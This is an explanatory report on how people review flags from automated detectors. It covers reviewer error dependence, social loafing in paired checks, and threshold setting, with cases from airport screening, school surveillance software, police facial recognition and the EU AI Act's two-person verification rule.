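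Nobody has good figures for how dependent human errors usually are. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's dependence levels had no documented basis, although engineers have used them for over four decades. Their own preliminary estimates, from student operators on a simulated nuclear plant, ranged from about 20% to 100%. These estimates come from eight pairs of actions, each with only one or two joint failures, and may be too high if pairs that never failed together were left out. They also concern successive actions by the same operator, so they are at best a rough guide to how dependent two reviewers' errors are.

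Using people from different teams may not be enough to make their errors independent. Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* that dependence comes from a shared mistaken view of the situation, which an organisation's culture can pass from one crew to another. They say new information is the best way to break this dependence, provided that people don't explain the information away. A second reviewer is therefore likely to add more by consulting a different source than by rereading the first reviewer's notes.

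### Requiring one confirmation instead of all

Letting either reviewer escalate makes it much easier for a sensitive detector to catch more dangers than a strict one, but it also leads to more action on false flags. To catch more than the strict detector's 72 dangers, two independent reviewers would each have to pass on only about 51% of true flags, compared with 87% if both had to confirm. The rule also doesn't help reviewers who see only the flag tell true flags from false ones. If the PPV were 25% and each reviewer acted on a matching 25% of flags, the pair would act on 44% of flags instead of 6%, but three-quarters of their actions would still be needless.

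The rule also changes which flags the second reviewer sees if the two work in sequence. When both must confirm, the second reviewer needs to look only at the 558 flags that the first confirmed, 15% of which are true. When either can escalate, the second looks at the 1,535 flags that the first rejected, of which only about 0.6% are true. The second reviewer would then have much more reason to dismiss flags, so the 90% in the calculation may be far too optimistic. Mixing in some flags that the first reviewer confirmed could help, though it would add work.

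A compromise is to use three reviewers and act when at least two judge a flag to be real. If their errors are independent, people would act on about 92 dangers and 282 false flags, which is more dangers and fewer false flags than with a single reviewer. The third person needs to look only when the first two disagree.

### Setting the threshold for the detector and the person together

In the calculations so far, r mostly stays the same when the threshold changes. In practice, a lower threshold gives people more to do, which can lower r. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) uses signal detection theory to model both an automated monitor and the human it alerts, who examines the evidence and confirms or rejects the alert. The monitor and the human receive imperfect information that partly overlaps.

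Sorkin and Woods showed that an automated monitor and a human together do not perform best at the threshold designers usually chose, which gave the monitor alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. The performance of the whole system depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with the human's way of monitoring, and they concluded that adjusting the threshold to suit the human's workload could greatly improve performance. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods's analysis also showed that a human with an automated monitor may do better than a human alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

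The table shows why, using a simple version of the problem in which the sensitive detector's d′ stays at 3.7 and only its threshold varies. One reviewer has time to check 600 flags, chooses them at random and passes on 90% of the true ones among them. Nobody acts on the other flags.

| False-alarm rate | Flags | Dangers flagged | Dangers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 173 | 73 | 66 |
| 0.5% | 586 | 87 | 78 |
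| 1% | 1,091 | 92 | 45 |
| 2% | 2,093 | 95 | 25 |

For the detector alone, the 2% setting is the best one if an unanswered danger is about 470 times as bad as a needless response. With the reviewer, it leads to action on less than a third as many dangers as the 0.5% setting. (With those costs, acting automatically on all 2,093 flags would be better still, so the reviewer makes sense only if there is some other reason to require one.)

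Much of this loss comes from choosing flags at random. If the reviewer started with the strongest flags, they would pass on about 78 dangers at any setting that produced at least 600 flags, because running out of time partway down a ranked list has the same effect as raising the threshold. Ranking helps less if the reviewer rushes to finish the whole list, or has learned from hundreds of false flags to expect false alarms.

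A lower threshold can also help the person, as it did in the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe. But they point out that more alarms mean more interruptions to other work, even if the person answers them late. Their lower threshold raised the number of alarms only from 46 to 58 per 80 aircraft, while lowering the threshold in the table enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 2% multiplies the number of flags by 12.

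## Evidence on people reviewing automated flags, singly and in layers

Requiring a second person to confirm a flag adds protection only if that person checks it properly. In most experiments, people checked less when they knew someone else was also responsible, and pairs often caught no more errors than one person. Reviewers also accept false flags. As a result, police have handcuffed a schoolboy over a crisp packet and arrested innocent people.

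### Whether a second person catches more

Industries where mistakes can be deadly often have one person check another's work. Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that people trust these checks despite a lack of supporting evidence.

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an early test with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Using a simple flight simulator, they followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated monitor alerted them when something needed a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the monitor could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

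On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unreported events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that pairs did no better than people working alone on either measure. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement that big, but it could have failed to detect an improvement of half an event. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do and may have been too busy to help much.

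Students who were warned that people rely too much on automated aids, and told to check every message, obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions from the aid, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students only that they must check made no clear difference, and neither did adding the word "verify" to each message. The warning did not reduce the number of events students missed when the aid failed to report them.

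In a later experiment in Berlin, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) measured how often each person checked an automated process. People who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked it less than people working alone, and were more likely to miss a failure. But those working alone checked nearly everything, so a pair could have done little better.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) repeated the comparison with 36 people. For 48 minutes, participants did two other tasks in a simulated chemical plant while an automated system diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers 144 times. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings. The researchers told some participants that a partner at the next desk was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

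| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
| At least one member of a pair | 125 |
| Two independent people, each checking as often as someone alone (calculated) | 137 |

The difference between 112 and 125 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that reduced effort can cancel the benefit of a second person. Their data are equally consistent with reduced effort cancelling only part of that benefit. Pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked while people working alone left 32, and with probably only nine pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. However, the pairs' advantage was largest in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more and members of pairs slightly less.

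The automated system in that experiment never failed, but the one in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) did. Members of pairs who expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two members together did no better than one person.

The effect of a 25% loss depends on how well people do alone. If one person alone finds 60% of failures, each member of a pair finds 45%, and together, working independently, they find about 70%, which is still better than one person. But if one person alone finds 89%, each member finds 67% and the pair finds 89%, which is no improvement. A second checker therefore helps least when the first is already good, and a pair can do worse than one excellent checker.

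### Why people check less when someone else is checking

Psychologists call this reduced effort social loafing. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, explains it with Karau and Williams's theory that people work hard on a shared task only as far as they expect their effort to produce a result they value. A second check seldom changes the result if the first person is careful. If nobody can tell which of two people missed an error, neither has much to lose by checking less.

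If this is right, people should loaf less when their own work is visible. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) tested this with 46 people. Those who believed they had a partner checked less and missed more failures, but the effect was weaker if they also expected feedback on their own performance. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, people with a partner who expected such feedback did about as well as people working alone, and pairs then found more failures than one person.

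People's effort also depends on what they believe about their partner. Bertović describes a study by Marold (2011) in which people loafed if the researcher said their partner was motivated, but worked harder if the partner seemed likely to slack. If a first reviewer is known to be careful, colleagues may therefore check less carefully.

In many organisations, the second person sees a case only after the first has finished. Cymek and Manzey (2022) had pairs check the quality of chemical products in this way. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone.

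Bertović's own experiments had a different result. People checked inspection data for defects, and those who expected a second inspector to follow them worked as hard as those who did not. Second inspectors who heard that the first was very experienced did better. They may have wanted to live up to their colleague's standard, or they may not have believed the description. In the 2022 experiment, people could see that the first person was reliable, which is probably more persuasive than being told.

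People can put less effort into a review without appearing to. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. The pictures were blurred except in a small window that students moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. The robot made no mistakes in the first three-quarters of the task, then missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, while those working alone found 4.2, even though both groups uncovered almost all of every board. A record that a reviewer opened an image, or even looked at every part of it, is therefore weak evidence that they thought about it.

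The automation in most of these experiments was nearly always right, whereas most flags about rare dangers are false. Loafing seems likely in both cases, because a second reviewer has little reason to expect a check to change anything. But these experiments did not test for loafing when most flags were false.

They also let either person catch an error alone. If both people must confirm a flag, the harm from loafing depends on whether a reviewer who doesn't check the flag approves or dismisses it. Approving lets false flags through, while dismissing discards true flags, and those losses compound with each layer of review.

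### Airport screeners who overrule a detector

At some airports, software that detects explosives marks suspicious areas on the X-ray image of a bag, and a screener decides whether the alarm is real. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested this arrangement with 122 airport security screeners, using a simulated X-ray task in which they varied the detector's reliability.

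Screeners complied less when fewer of the alarms were true. When the false-alarm rate was 20% and 30% of the alarms were true (a PPV of 0.3), they ignored about half of the true alarms.

In the chemical plant experiments, students who could check alarms quickly and with certainty rarely ignored them, even at a PPV of 0.1. Screeners could also check the X-ray image themselves, but it may not show whether an alarm is false, because explosives need not have a recognisable shape. If a screener sees nothing suspicious, the alarm may be false, or the detector may have picked up something the screener can't see. A screener who has met many false alarms will tend to assume that the alarm is false.

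The detector helped screeners a lot when they did less well without it and it was good at telling explosives from harmless objects, but only a little when they already did well without it. Screeners' judgement is therefore least useful as a check on the detector when the detector helps them most.

Real screeners have even more reason to distrust alarms. A PPV of 0.3 with a false-alarm rate of 20% means that at least 8% of the bags in the test contained explosives. At a real airport almost none do, so practically every explosives alarm outside of tests is false. But real screeners also have far more to lose by ignoring a bomb.

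Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when the PPV is below 0.5. One such instruction is to send every flagged bag for a further search, such as a swab for explosives, whatever the image looks like. This would keep screeners from dismissing true alarms, but with a false-alarm rate of 20% it would mean searching one in five harmless bags. The rule is practical only if the detector gives fewer false alarms or the further search is quick.

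### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, an AI camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's crisp packet as a gun. Omnilert, which makes the system, told the BBC that its review team had verified the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The safety team found no weapon and cancelled the alert.

The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old student, and found that he was unarmed.

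The company's reviewers accepted a false flag, but the district's safety team correctly rejected it. If police had come only after both teams confirmed the alert, the second review would have protected the student. But the principal could act on the alert without the safety team's approval, so one confirmation was enough.

The school needed a way to make sure that a cancellation reached everyone who had received the alert, and that anyone about to call the police checked the alert's status first. Adding a third reviewer would not have ensured either. But a principal who waits for confirmation while a student really has a gun may lose the time needed to protect people. One solution is for the principal to start precautions at once, such as locking doors, but tell police whether anyone has confirmed the weapon.

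### Monitoring of students' messages

Many American schools use software to look for signs of violence or self-harm in what students write on school accounts. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle, one such service, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms caused by homework.

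Gaggle's staff review flagged material before the company alerts a school, so many of these false flags had apparently passed one human check. The figures don't show how good that check was, because they leave out the flags that the staff dismissed. They also don't show how many students in danger the software or the staff missed.

A PPV of about one-third can be acceptable if the response is a discreet look at the message. At that PPV there are about two false flags for every real one, so reading them is worthwhile as long as missing a real problem is more than twice as bad as reading a harmless message. If the response is a police visit, a false flag does much more harm, and the same PPV may be far too low.

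The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested in 2023 after monitoring software flagged a joke she had made in an online chat. The software had correctly found threatening words, but judging whether they were a threat required knowing the conversation. A Tennessee law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately. This gives staff a strong reason to report doubtful flags, since they may get into trouble for withholding one but not for reporting a joke.

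### Facial recognition matches

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. Live systems check people passing a camera against a watch list, while retrospective searches check a picture from a crime against a database of photographs. In both, a person usually reviews the match before anyone acts on it.

For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) followed six trials and analysed 42 matches. Police operators rejected 16 matches as not credible and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom only eight were the person on the watch list.

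The operators rejected 16 matches but accepted 14 false ones. Even if all 16 rejected matches were false, the operators accepted 47% of the 30 matches known or assumed to be false. These were early trials, and operators had only moments to decide.

The force's system has since become much more accurate. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts out of about 2,000, after scanning more than three million faces. At that rate, an operator who accepted every match without checking would be right more than 99% of the time. Having so few false alerts is good for people who walk past the cameras, but it makes careless review hard to notice and gives operators little practice in rejecting false matches.

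Retrospective searches are harder to review because the software returns a list of people who look alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) found that people given such lists made mistakes in about half of cases. Passport officers who did similar work every day were no better than untrained students, but specialist facial examiners had an error rate about 20 percentage points lower. This suggests that experience alone does not make someone a good reviewer.

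The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 American police departments had arrested people after software matched them to a suspect, without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In April 2025, New York police arrested a man after software suggested him as a possible match and the victim picked him from a set of photographs. According to the New York Times, he was eight inches taller and about 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described.

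The victim's identification was likely to repeat the software's mistake, even though it looks like a separate confirmation. Facial recognition picks out people who resemble the suspect, so an innocent person it selects will probably look right to a witness too. Height, weight or the location of a phone would have been a better check, because the software had not used them. Detroit's police agreed in a 2024 settlement not to put someone in a photo line-up based on a facial recognition match alone.

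### The European rule that two people must confirm

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation may not act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification systems identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

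EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Mistakes in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, so the requirement may not apply where people most need it. Other parts of the Act still forbid police from relying solely on the system's output for a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027, so no one has experience yet of how well it works.

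The rule helps more when the two people's errors are more independent. Suppose each accepts 47% of false matches, as the London operators did. If their errors are independent, both will accept about 22%, but if they always make the same mistakes, both will still accept 47%. Two checks will also discard more true matches than one.

The word "separately" could simply mean that each person records a decision. The Act's introductory text says that the two people may come from the same organisation, that one may be the system's operator, and that automatic logs of their separate decisions could be enough. The circuit-board experiment suggests that such logs won't show whether either person paid attention. The experiments on paired checkers also suggest that the second person will often look less closely if they can see that a careful colleague has already confirmed the match.

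An organisation could serve the rule's purpose better by hiding each reviewer's decision from the other until both have finished. It could also mix in test matches whose answers it knows, and tell each reviewer how many they got right. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images. Individual results would give reviewers the accountability that made pairs useful in Cymek's experiments, and would reveal people who approve everything.

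The tests should include plenty of false matches. Otherwise, if more than 99% of real matches are correct, reviewers will learn to expect matches to be correct, much as users of AI coding agents may get used to approving prompts. Too many tests would take time from real cases and could mislead reviewers about how often the system is wrong, so managers should also tell them the real PPV.

Two people who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may still make the same mistakes, so one of them should also have other information, such as the person's height or known whereabouts. This is easier in a retrospective search, where investigators may have days to find other evidence. With a live camera, reviewers may have only seconds before the person disappears into the crowd, as four people did in the London trials. Officers can instead stop the person, speak to them and check their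 identity, but if the match is wrong, they will have stopped an innocent person.
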